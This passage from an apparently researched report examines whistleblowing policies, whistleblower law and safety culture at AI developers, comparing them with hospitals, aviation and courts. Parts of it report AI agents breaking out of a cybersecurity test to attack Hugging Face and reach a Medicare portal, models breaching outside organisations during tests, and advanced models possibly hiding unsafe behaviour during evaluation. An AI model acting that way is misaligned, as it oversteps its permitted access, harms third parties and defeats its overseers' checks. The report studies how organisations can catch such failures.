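Some of these answers are generous to the companies. The question about reporting outside the company covered journalists and civil-society groups as well as regulators, but OpenAI supported its answer of "fully" by citing its protection for reports to government agencies. OpenAI's current policy lists media leaks as a form of misconduct. Google counted its code of conduct as a public whistleblowing policy, whereas AIWI classes Google DeepMind's policy as unpublished. All four companies also claimed that their investigators can look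 into senior management and hire outside experts without approval, which outsiders can't verify.

OpenAI has published the most detail. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, staff can report misconduct, such as fraud or an intentional breach of the company's AI policies, or they can raise an "AI safety concern", such as a missing safeguard. OpenAI prefers them to discuss safety concerns in the normal course of work. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, this is what happens:

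1. The employee goes to the Compliance team, directly or through the anonymous Integrity Line.
2. Compliance consults people who know the subject and asks whether the right decision-makers had enough information.
3. It either concludes that they have dealt with the matter properly or passes the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a committee of the board.
4. It tells the employee when the review is over.

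OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation, which is defensible because people can disagree in good faith about whether a new model is too dangerous to release. Much depends on how seriously Compliance takes the second step. When Rodney Rocha requested photographs of Columbia's wing, NASA's managers had the authority to refuse. Checking only whether the right people had made the decision would therefore not have helped him, but checking whether they knew enough to make it might have.

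AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company, and credits OpenAI with at least partly addressing 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It praises improvements such as deadlines to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. However, these deadlines apply only to reports of misconduct. The policy gives employees who raise a safety concern no deadline for an answer and no way to appeal if they disagree with it. AIWI also doubts whether the promises against retaliation are legally enforceable.

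Anthropic lists three channels for its staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous line for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities. It has published the policy behind the anonymous line, but AIWI points out that the published policy covers only these breaches and that unpublished policies cover other concerns. Anthropic also revises the rules from time to time, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. An employee who thinks a revision has made the rules too weak has no breach to report, so she would have to raise her concern through the forum or with her manager.

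METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found some form of accountability in the policies of all 12 developers covered by its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* compared seven companies and found that they differed widely in what staff could report, how far the company protected those who did, and how independent the review was. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI says that one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign among the company's employees.

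None of the six developers that AIWI rated for transparency publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to the people who make them. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of about 70 Dutch companies published whistleblowing statistics, so doing this would not be unusual. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a new channel has made staff more willing to report, as Denmark's change in the law did for air traffic controllers.

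### Legal protection

A company's promise not to retaliate is worth more if a court will enforce it. In December 2026, the position is roughly this:

| | Who has protection | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff whose work concerns critical safety risks | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law itself | In force since January 2026 |
| European Union rules | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law, now including the AI Act | In force |
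| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Current and former employees and contractors | A substantial and specific danger, a security weakness, or a breach of federal law | Not passed |

Under SB 53, a danger counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. An engineer who reports that a model could help someone poison 20 people would therefore not be protected unless the company had also broken the law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of people the law protects. SB 53 may not protect a recruiter who overhears that a team skipped a test, although it does protect a member of that team.

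The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and tell directors about reports every quarter. AIWI could not find the monthly updates or quarterly reports in OpenAI's policy, though OpenAI may provide them in practice. OpenAI does let all its staff use the anonymous channel, which goes further than the law seems to require.

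European rules protect more kinds of people, as OpenAI's appendix for its EU staff shows. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, explicit protection for reports about the AI Act begins in August 2026. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. To be protected, an employee still has to report a breach of the law. This is less of an obstacle than in most of the United States, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may itself be a breach. Employees who go to the press are protected only in limited circumstances, for instance if the danger is imminent or the authorities failed to act in time.

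The American federal bill grew partly out of the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect someone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger. Federal employees have had this standard for decades, and it does not require anyone to predict a catastrophe. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists reinstatement and double the lost pay among the remedies for a worker who suffers retaliation.

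The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to hurry the bill through in late September, and that it was still pending in November. He had also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

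A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers disclose risks and safety incidents, and would replace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By 1 December one of its sponsors was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require developers to protect whistleblowers (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

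AIWI warns staff that reporting internally carries its own risks, and cites research in which internal whistleblowers made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. That figure alone doesn't show that reporting externally is safer. If 90% of all whistleblowers report internally, they would make up 90% of retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer first is sound either way. Karl Koch, who leads AIWI, co-wrote the article with Sayidali and Ganz, so AIWI's and the article's assessments of the industry are not independent of each other.

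These laws are all designed for serious matters. Most of the reports that make aviation or a hospital ward safer concern small faults and near misses, which would meet neither California's threshold nor the federal one. Whether an AI developer hears about such problems depends on whether its teams are used to mentioning them.

### How companies and their employees behaved in 2026

In January 2026, the same month as its new policy, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns a few weeks earlier. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her colleagues may not be able to either. If people learn from what happens to those who speak up,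 some will have become more cautious whatever the reason for her dismissal.

Several later incidents show how quickly companies found problems and told others about them. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier, on 16 July.

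OpenAI then let outsiders investigate, which organisations under suspicion often avoid. On 26 August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, published their own reports alongside OpenAI's. METR's investigation, which it described as brief, concentrated on the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Its report is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the weakness beforehand and mentioned it.

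OpenAI was slower to tell Australia that in June its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The company knew about it in August and reported it on 10 September, between ten days and six weeks later. It may have needed some of that time to establish what had happened. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell California about a critical safety incident, although that duty covers only certain serious incidents and doesn't extend to other governments. Like the American contractors who left known injuries out of their logs, OpenAI already had the information.

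On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest of them in April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it said that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A pause delays a company in a competitive market, so it is stronger evidence of priorities than a statement of values. But the pause came after the breaches, and Anthropic chose what to include in its account. At least three months passed between the earliest breach and the disclosure. Perhaps nobody noticed the breach, or perhaps someone did and the concern went no further. Better monitoring would help in the first case and an easier way to report in the second.

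More than 1,100 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 open letter that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed, compared with 13 people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024. The 2024 signatories were criticising companies that could punish them, whereas employees take little risk in signing a letter their employer supports. The 2026 letter is therefore good evidence of what many employees believe, but weak evidence that they would object to a decision their managers had made. In the terms of the normative conflict model, they dissented from how the industry behaves, but not necessarily from their own company.

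Congress may soon ask AI companies for more detail. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats, who won both chambers in November, have signalled they will examine how these companies disclose safety incidents.

### Staff who hide their use of AI

Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Among employees who used AI at work, 57% said they had hidden it and presented AI-generated work as their own. Almost half admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, for example by putting sensitive company information into a free public chatbot. Two-thirds had relied on AI output without checking it, and 56% had made mistakes because of AI.

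Admissions like these probably understate the problem, since someone who conceals AI use from her manager may also conceal it from a researcher. They also range from pasting a client's accounts into a public chatbot, which exposes confidential data, to not mentioning that a chatbot tidied some prose, which may harm nobody. Only about 40% of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, so some may hide their use because they don't know whether it is allowed.

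Software companies have since published their own surveys. In WalkMe's, released in August 2025, 78% of about 1,000 American workers had used AI tools that their employer had not approved, and nearly half had hidden their use to avoid being judged. In an earlier survey by Ivanti, about a third of people who used generative AI at work kept it secret. Both companies sell products that help employers manage technology, so they have a reason to make the problem look large. The figures also depend heavily on how the questions were worded. Anyone who once used an unapproved translation tool could count towards the 78%, whereas keeping AI use secret suggests more deliberate behaviour.

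People who expect others to think less of them for using AI seem to be right. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Jessica Reif and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with about 4,400 participants. People expected others to see them as lazier and less competent if they used AI, and observers did judge AI users this way. *The transparency dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, which found that others trusted people less if they disclosed using AI. They trusted people even less if someone else exposed their AI use, so disclosure was the safer choice only for people who were likely to be caught.

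Secrecy also makes it hard to learn the group norm. If everyone in an office uses a chatbot and conceals it, a newcomer sees a group that doesn't use AI, and she will probably hide her own use as well. Managers see the same thing and may conclude that the policy works. When the chatbot makes a mistake, an employee can't report it without revealing that she used it, so the employer gets no warning.

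*Safety First* (2026) used 11 statements to measure employees' psychological safety and also recorded whether, how often and for how long they had used AI tools. Adding a question about whether employees report the tools' errors would connect this kind of research with safety citizenship.

### Reporting AI errors in hospitals and courts

Hospitals have a long-established system for reporting faulty equipment, and it covers some AI. If a medical device may have caused a death, American hospitals must report the death to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer, normally within ten working days. If it may have caused a serious injury, they must report that to the manufacturer. These rules cover software that counts as a device, such as a program that checks scans for signs of a stroke. They generally don't cover a tool that only drafts a doctor's notes, so an error there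 goes into the hospital's own incident system, if anyone reports it.

In *More than algorithms* (2023), David Lyell and colleagues found 266 safety events involving machine-learning devices in the FDA's database between 2015 and October 2021. A patient came to harm in 16% of them. The device was at fault in 93% of the events, most often because of problems with the data that went into it. Mistakes in how people used the device were involved in 7%, but these events were about four times as likely to involve harm.

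A count of 266 in nearly seven years doesn't show that medical AI was safe. For a fault in ordinary equipment, it can be enough to know how many errors people report, but with AI it also matters how many they notice:

reports = errors × share that staff notice × share of those that staff report

Suppose a program misses 100 fractures, and doctors notice 60 of them and report one in six of those. The hospital receives ten reports. If the doctors come to trust the program and check its work less carefully, they might notice only 30. The hospital then receives five reports, although the program misses as many fractures as before and more patients go home untreated. Doctors may also under-report their own mistakes in using the program because they would be reporting themselves.

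An independent check of past scans, like the chart reviews in Edmondson's study, would help to show whether the program was making fewer errors or doctors were noticing fewer. Legal duties alone won't provide this check, because a hospital can't report errors that nobody noticed. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities once its postponed rules apply. In the United States, the version of the FRONTIER Act that Saxena describes would place the lightest requirements on companies that only use other companies' AI.

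In court, each side has a reason to look for the other's mistakes. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the court. The lawyers who had cited them kept defending them for weeks, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He noted that matters would have looked quite different if they had admitted the error early. Courts around the world have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings. Opponents and judges found many of the errors, so these cases include mistakes that lawyers' own reporting would have missed.

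## Do the findings carry over to organisations that build or use advanced AI?

Some of the findings probably carry over, especially those about what makes people willing to report a problem, but nobody seems to have tested this directly at an AI company. Findings from trades in which workers can see the danger and may get hurt themselves are less likely to carry over. The nearest precedent is medicine, where hospitals have tried for about twenty years to copy the practices of aviation and nuclear power. Getting staff to report more problems has proved easier than showing that fewer patients are seriously harmed.

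### How hospitals tried to copy aviation

American airlines averaged 13.9 deaths per million flights from 1990 to 2001, and 1.6 over the next ten years. Chassin and Loeb (2013), in *High-Reliability Health Care*, used these figures to argue that even a very safe industry can keep improving. They worked for the Joint Commission, which accredits or certifies more than 20,000 American health care organisations. They compared the average hospital with the five hallmarks of high-reliability organisations and found nearly the opposite. Staff cleaned their hands only about 40% of the times they should have. The machines around a single patient could sound several hundred alarms a day, of which perhaps 85% to 99% signalled no danger, so staff turned the alarms down or ignored them.

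Chassin and Loeb concluded that hospitals could not adopt a nuclear plant's methods as they were. One reason is that hospitals have too many problems. If 1,000 employees each reported one hazard a week and managers could deal with only 100, the other 900 reports would go unanswered and staff would learn that reporting achieves nothing. A nuclear plant's routines are also meant to keep an almost perfect process that way, so they are little help with a process that fails half the time. Chassin and Loeb therefore set out four stages of progress, named beginning, developing, advancing and approaching. They did not include a fifth stage for hospitals that had achieved high reliability, because they knew of no such hospital.

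Hospitals did make progress on specific problems. In the Joint Commission's own projects, hand cleaning rose from 47.5% to 81% at eight hospitals, and the share of patient handovers with missing information fell from 41% to 18% at ten organisations. The project teams used methods from manufacturing to find particular causes, such as empty gel dispensers. But Chassin and Loeb give no figures for comparison hospitals, and practical fixes such as keeping dispensers full are different from changing what staff believe.

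There is still little research on whole programmes. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) found only 11 suitable studies from 2016 to 2025. In one of them, serious safety events at 32 children's hospitals fell by 32% in three years, but this study also had no comparison group. The most informative study, of US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and clinics, used the same staff survey to compare 18 facilities that had started a high-reliability programme with 121 others.

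| Change in survey score | With the programme | Comparison facilities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teamwork | +4.87 | +4.41 | 0.46 |
| Just culture | +0.32 | −0.60 | 0.92 |
| Openness about errors | +4.95 | +3.25 | 1.70 |

Teamwork rose at the 18 facilities, but the comparison facilities had about 90% of the same rise, so a study without them would have credited the programme with all of it. The evidence for greater openness about errors is more convincing. Staff at the 18 facilities also reported more safety events, but their trust did not improve more than elsewhere. Recorded harm rose slightly at the 18 facilities and fell at the comparison facilities, with no clear difference in the most serious events. Morales and colleagues think that better reporting and detection explain the rise in recorded harm. That is plausible, since Edmondson's better-led hospital units also recorded more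 drug errors, but it means the study can't show whether patients became safer.

Hospitals also tend to rate themselves generously. *High Reliability Organization (HRO) Principles and Patient Safety* (Vogus, Lee and Mossburg, 2025) mentions a survey of 46 children's hospitals in which 80% put themselves in the top stage, "approaching" high reliability. *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021) compared such ratings with patient harm at 25 children's hospitals. The overall rating had no clear link with serious harm, but hospitals that rated their safety culture higher had less of it (an odds ratio of 0.63). This is encouraging, but the researchers tested several ratings, and with four independent ratings, chance would produce at least one such result about 19% of the time.

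The gains can also disappear. *In Conversation with Timothy Vogus about High Reliability Organization (HRO) Principles* (Vogus, Lee and Mossburg, 2025) describes a children's intensive care unit that became highly reliable under a new leader, who deferred to the respiratory therapists on everything to do with breathing, even over higher-status doctors. When the leader left, the unit went back to its old ways. Vogus admits that researchers still have no clear model for making an unreliable organisation reliable, and he doubts that a hospital can do it by combining existing tools such as team huddles and ward rounds. An AI company that copied aviation's checklists and reporting forms could likewise fail to become reliable.

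*Values-Based Leadership in Modern Medicine* (2026) suggests that aviation was an awkward model for hospitals because flying is standardised and predictable, while patients are not. AI is more like medicine in this respect, because developers often replace their models and users can ask a model almost anything.

### The case for transfer

Because human organisations deploy every AI system, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) argues that where a mistake could be catastrophic, the people and the software together must work as a high-reliability organisation. A deployer therefore has to judge its own organisation as well as the product. This requirement would rule out some uses. Police in South Wales tried face recognition at 15 public events, where it found 234 people with outstanding warrants and gave 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alerts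 were wrong. Dietterich thinks a police force could use the software safely if somebody checked every alert. An officer with the same software in a body camera could not check an alert while confronting a person she believes to be armed.

In Dietterich's account of high-reliability organisations, anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations. A 2019 incident at OpenAI shows why a developer might want this. Researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while training a language model. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to produce it. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the training had finished. They later wrote that a cord that any rater could pull, like the one on Toyota's assembly lines, could have prevented it.

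Dietterich also wants AI systems to monitor their human colleagues for overconfidence and complacency, and to halt work when they detect either. This seems riskier, because engineers might say less if software assessed their attitudes. In the Chilean stores, workers who worried about spying cooperated less with their observers.

Others have reached similar conclusions from different starting points. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, named organisational failure as one of four main sources of danger and recommended that developers build a safety culture. Roel Dobbe, a Dutch researcher, drew seven lessons for AI from the work of Nancy Leveson, an American engineer who studies accidents in software-controlled systems. Leveson's central idea is that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who run it, and that a system can fail even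 when every part works as intended.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe a case from American health care. A model chose patients for extra care by using their past medical costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Even perfect cost predictions would not have corrected this, but somebody who knew how patients get care might have, if the developers had listened.

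Kroll and colleagues also point out that software companies already have a successful reliability culture of their own, known as site reliability engineering. Its main tool is an error budget, which works like this:

1. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept, for example that a service may be unavailable for 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month.
2. Engineers measure the failures.
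3. If the failures use up the allowance, the team delays new features until the service is reliable again.
4. Senior managers can overrule the delay, but they then have to explain themselves in a review.

An error budget gives an engineer who wants to delay a launch a rule agreed in advance to point to, so she doesn't have to rely on her courage alone. It works for outages because they are common, easy to count and expensive for the company. A company can't run an error budget for a disaster that must not happen even once, but it could commit in advance to delaying a launch if safety tests fail.

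"Affirmative safety", a 2024 paper by Akash Wasil and colleagues, made the most concrete proposal for regulators. A developer would have to show that its activities keep certain risks below limits that a regulator sets. The evidence would cover the model and the organisation, and could include an independent assessment of the organisation's safety culture.

Children's hospitals rated themselves generously, and independent assessment would help to correct this. But if permission to train or release a model depended on the result, managers would have a reason to coach their staff. Reader and colleagues saw the same danger in ranking air traffic providers. A regulator might get more honest answers if it set no pass mark but required the assessment and checked that the company had acted on it. The hospital evidence also suggests that assessors should look at what happened to particular reports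 as well as using a questionnaire.

### Three reasons for doubt

David Manheim, who researches AI policy, argued in 2023 that a safety culture is essential in AI but will be hard to build. Without one, he expects audits and standards to become box-ticking. Safety cultures in other fields grew around dangers that people agreed on, faced regularly and could prepare for with checklists and drills. AI specialists disagree about the risks, many of which are rare or lie in the future, and the harm would often fall on other people. They also bring habits from universities, where few researchers worry about the consequences of their work, and from start-ups, which prize speed.

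Manheim also contrasted AI companies with airlines and nuclear operators, which accept that everything stops if there is a safety problem. Anthropic's pause in 2026 weakened this contrast, though stopping after an incident is easier to justify to colleagues than stopping because something looks odd.

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, raised a deeper objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in the long run in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In such systems, parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and one failure leads to the next before people can intervene. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and 100 parts form 4,950. An extra safety device is another part, so it can also create new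 ways to fail.

Researchers who studied high-reliability organisations replied that some aircraft carriers and nuclear plants run such systems with hardly any serious accidents. These records don't refute Perrow, because an organisation with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year would still have an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one. Its chance of getting through fifty years would be only 36%, or about 61% if a good culture halved the yearly risk. That would be a great improvement for a factory, but the remaining risk would still be too high if nobody could recover from the catastrophe.

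Perrow classed research and development firms as complex but loosely coupled, since a laboratory can usually wait before dealing with a puzzling result. Much of the work at an AI developer is also loosely coupled, because a team can stop a training run and discuss it. A software agent that acts on live systems within seconds is much more tightly coupled. If Perrow is right, safety culture is most likely to help before release, and limits on what agents can do matter more afterwards.

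Kroll and colleagues want AI companies to learn from older industries, but they warn that managers can't simply install a culture. A culture can make it acceptable for a junior engineer to contradict a senior one, but the objection stops a launch only if someone with the authority to stop it acts. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers repeatedly warned about launching in the cold, but managers under pressure went ahead. Companies sometimes appoint an official critic to prevent this, but experiments with a devil's advocate have found little effect when everyone knows that the dissent is a formality. If an AI developer's in-house critic can't delay a release, the role may therefore make the company look careful without making it more careful.

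### Who gets hurt, and who notices?

Considering what each industrial finding depends on makes these doubts more precise. The comparisons in the rest of this section are inferences that nobody seems to have tested at AI companies.

Offshore supervisors gave self-preservation as one reason for safety citizenship, and workers' own perception of safety mattered most in high-risk construction work in South Korea. Both findings make sense where workers are in danger themselves. An engineer at an AI developer can approve a weak test without any immediate risk to herself. If the worst predictions about AI came true, she would suffer along with everybody else, but that prospect doesn't make her cautious in the way that standing at the edge of a roof would. Among deployers, personal risk depends on the work. A lawyer who files court decisions invented by AI may have to pay a fine, whereas a bank clerk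 who passes on a chatbot's bad advice harms a customer he may never meet.

Hospitals are a better guide to AI companies than building sites are, because a nurse's drug error, like an AI engineer's mistake, hurts someone else. However, the nurse can see her patient, while the engineer may never meet the people affected. In the Korean study, managers' commitment mattered most in low-risk work, where people feel safe. Desk work probably feels safe too, even when it endangers others. What managers reward should therefore matter more at an AI company than on a building site, and general appeals to be careful should achieve less. Letting engineers hear from people their systems have harmed might make up for some of the distance.

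Reporting becomes a habit when people see that it leads to repairs, but a fault can be repaired only if somebody notices it soon enough. In AI, a fault may be too rare for any one person to recognise. For example, if a model gave a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, a developer that tested it in 1,000 would have a 90% chance of seeing none. After release, ten million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers. But a deployer with 500 conversations a day would get one every twenty days on average, and might dismiss it as a one-off.

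A developer should therefore depend more on its deployers' reports than a pump manufacturer does, and would have to tell deployers what it changed in response if it wanted them to keep reporting. A month without reported problems is also weaker evidence of safety than in a factory, particularly since advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during tests. Both kinds of organisation could borrow another practice from site reliability engineering, where operators deliberately cause faults to see whether a service recovers. A hospital could, for example, slip 20 scans with known errors into the work of doctors who use an AI program, then count how many errors they noticed and how many of those they reported. It would have to do this without exposing any patient to a wrong diagnosis.

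### Is there agreement on what to report, and anyone to tell?

A safety climate score means little unless the people who answer the survey have the same dangers in mind. On a building site, nearly everyone agrees that a fall from the scaffolding is a danger. At an AI developer, one researcher may worry about a model that could help somebody make a weapon, and another about one that treats job applicants unfairly. Both might agree that "management places safety before production" but mean different things by it. People who want AI companies to copy older industries also disagree about which dangers to focus on. Hendrycks and colleagues concentrated on catastrophic risks, while Kroll and colleagues reject a focus on hypothetical future AI because they think it distracts from harm in real systems.

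Just culture also needs some agreement about what is dangerous, since it is hard to call an act reckless when competent colleagues dispute whether it was. Most organisations that deploy AI can agree more easily on what counts as an error. Doctors accept that a missed fracture is an error, as judges do for a citation to an invented court decision. A hospital could therefore use an ordinary climate questionnaire with a few extra statements about its AI tools. A developer's questionnaire needs statements about definite events, such as whether a failed test would delay a release. The developer should also decide what counts as failure before it sees the test result, when nobody yet knows whose launch a failure would affect.

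Danish air traffic controllers reported more once the law protected them, and American pilots can report to NASA in confidence. AI staff seem to have no similar neutral body to tell about small faults. Competition makes this worse. United Airlines' warning never reached TWA in 1974, and an AI developer has an additional reason to keep such a warning to itself, because it might reveal how the company trains its models.

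A hospital can report a faulty diagnostic program to the FDA, but a law firm whose chatbot makes an error may have only the supplier to tell, and may not want its clients to learn that it relied on a chatbot. Without a neutral body to receive reports, a better safety climate at one company should produce more reports there but do little to help its competitors. That body would have to offer confidentiality to companies as well as individuals. According to Kroll and colleagues, commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary safety efforts without outside supports, including this kind of protected reporting.

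### Changing teams and software colleagues

Groups need time to form norms and pass them on. The Chilean letters about teamwork seemed to work only in firms with low staff turnover, and the children's intensive care unit lost its good habits when one person left. AI specialists can change employers easily. Kroll and colleagues think this mobility gives them influence, because companies compete for them and some specialists will choose an employer that takes safety seriously.

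But a safety norm can weaken when people who support it leave in protest, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 30 of a developer's 100 researchers would object to a skipped test. If 15 of them resign after a dispute, and only one in five of their replacements would object, the number falls to 18. A developer should therefore put its precautions into fixed routines, such as a right for anyone on the team to halt a training run, instead of relying on a few respected people.

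In an organisation that uses AI, the staff may stay for years while the tool changes. Nurses may learn from experience when to distrust a program, and then an update may make that knowledge out of date. After a major update, they would be wise to be as cautious with the program as they would be with a new colleague, because nobody knows its weaknesses yet.

Safety citizenship also depends on somebody noticing the problem, and software agents now do some of the work during which people used to notice problems. Suppose ten engineers each have a 30% chance of noticing a flaw. If they notice independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 97%. If ten copies of one model replace them, each with the same 30% chance, and all detect the same flaws, the chance is only 30%. This is an extreme case, since copies with different tasks will detect different flaws and software can check far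 more work than a person can. It still suggests that a company should use different models to check each other, as Dietterich recommended, and should not count ten copies of one model as ten independent checks.

Assigning one person to watch the agents is a poor substitute. Kroll and colleagues point out that people who only supervise automation become complacent and lose track of what is happening, as the safety driver seems to have done when an Uber test car killed a woman in 2018. Developers can at least study an agent's records and retrain it, but a deployer may see only the finished work. Developers and deployers should both have some staff who still do the work themselves or examine random samples of it in full.

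Agents might be better than people at reporting in one respect, because they have no career to lose. A company can instruct them to report every anomaly, but it might then get far more reports than anybody can act on, a problem that Chassin and Loeb foresaw in hospitals. The identity findings come from studies of people, and nobody knows whether an agent has anything like a sense of "we", so these findings don't help with the agents themselves.

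### Company, mission, profession or safety team?

A researcher at an AI developer may identify with the company, its mission, the research profession or her own safety team, and each of these identities may come with different expectations. Studies of whistleblowing suggest that loyalty to the company would make her more willing to report a problem to her managers and less willing to report it to a regulator. At AI developers, though, it will be hard to separate the effect of loyalty from that of financial interest, because a scandal could reduce the value of employees' shares.

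Identifying with the research profession might help a researcher resist pressure from managers, but its effect also depends on what the profession values. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue acceptable goals. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. In this pilot study, one person judged all the papers, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. If the pattern holds, a researcher who takes her norms from the field will readily admit the weaknesses of her own work but may not think of asking an outsider to test it.

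Organisations that use AI often employ people with long-standing loyalties to a profession. A nurse has duties to her patients and a lawyer has duties to the court, whatever their employers prefer. A strong professional identity should therefore make them more willing to report an AI error that affects patients or the court. It could also make them hide their own use of AI if they expect colleagues to think less of them for it.

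A safety team has the same difficulty as the site managers whom Danish concrete crews saw as outsiders. If product engineers meet the safety team only when it blocks a launch, they may treat its rules as another group's rules. Making the team more close-knit would help its members support each other but might reduce their influence on everyone else. A safety researcher who works inside a product team could be more persuasive, much as a good foreman is, because she belongs to both groups. But she could also gradually adopt the product team's norms, so she would need regular contact with somebody outside it who can delay a release.

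The effect of a strong mission is the hardest to predict. Many people join AI developers because they want the technology to turn out well. According to Packer's model, committed members object when they think a norm is harming the group, and they can use the mission as a standard for criticising their managers. An engineer can argue that releasing a poorly tested model betrays the company's purpose, and see her objection as an act of loyalty.

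The same mission can justify haste. If staff believe the world will be safer when their company stays ahead of less careful rivals, every delay seems to put the mission at risk. The engineer may then keep quiet about the weak test for the sake of safety. Packer's model allows for this too, because the engineer sees more harm to the group in the delay than in the shortcut. Umphress and colleagues' surveys suggest that she might even help hide the problem if she also feels she owes the company something.

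These two companies would both score high on a survey of how strongly employees believe in the mission, so the survey could not distinguish them. It would be more useful to find out how colleagues reacted the last time somebody delayed a launch. If they respected that person's judgement, commitment to the mission probably supports dissent. If they complained that the delay had helped a competitor, strengthening that commitment would probably make employees less likely to raise the next warning.
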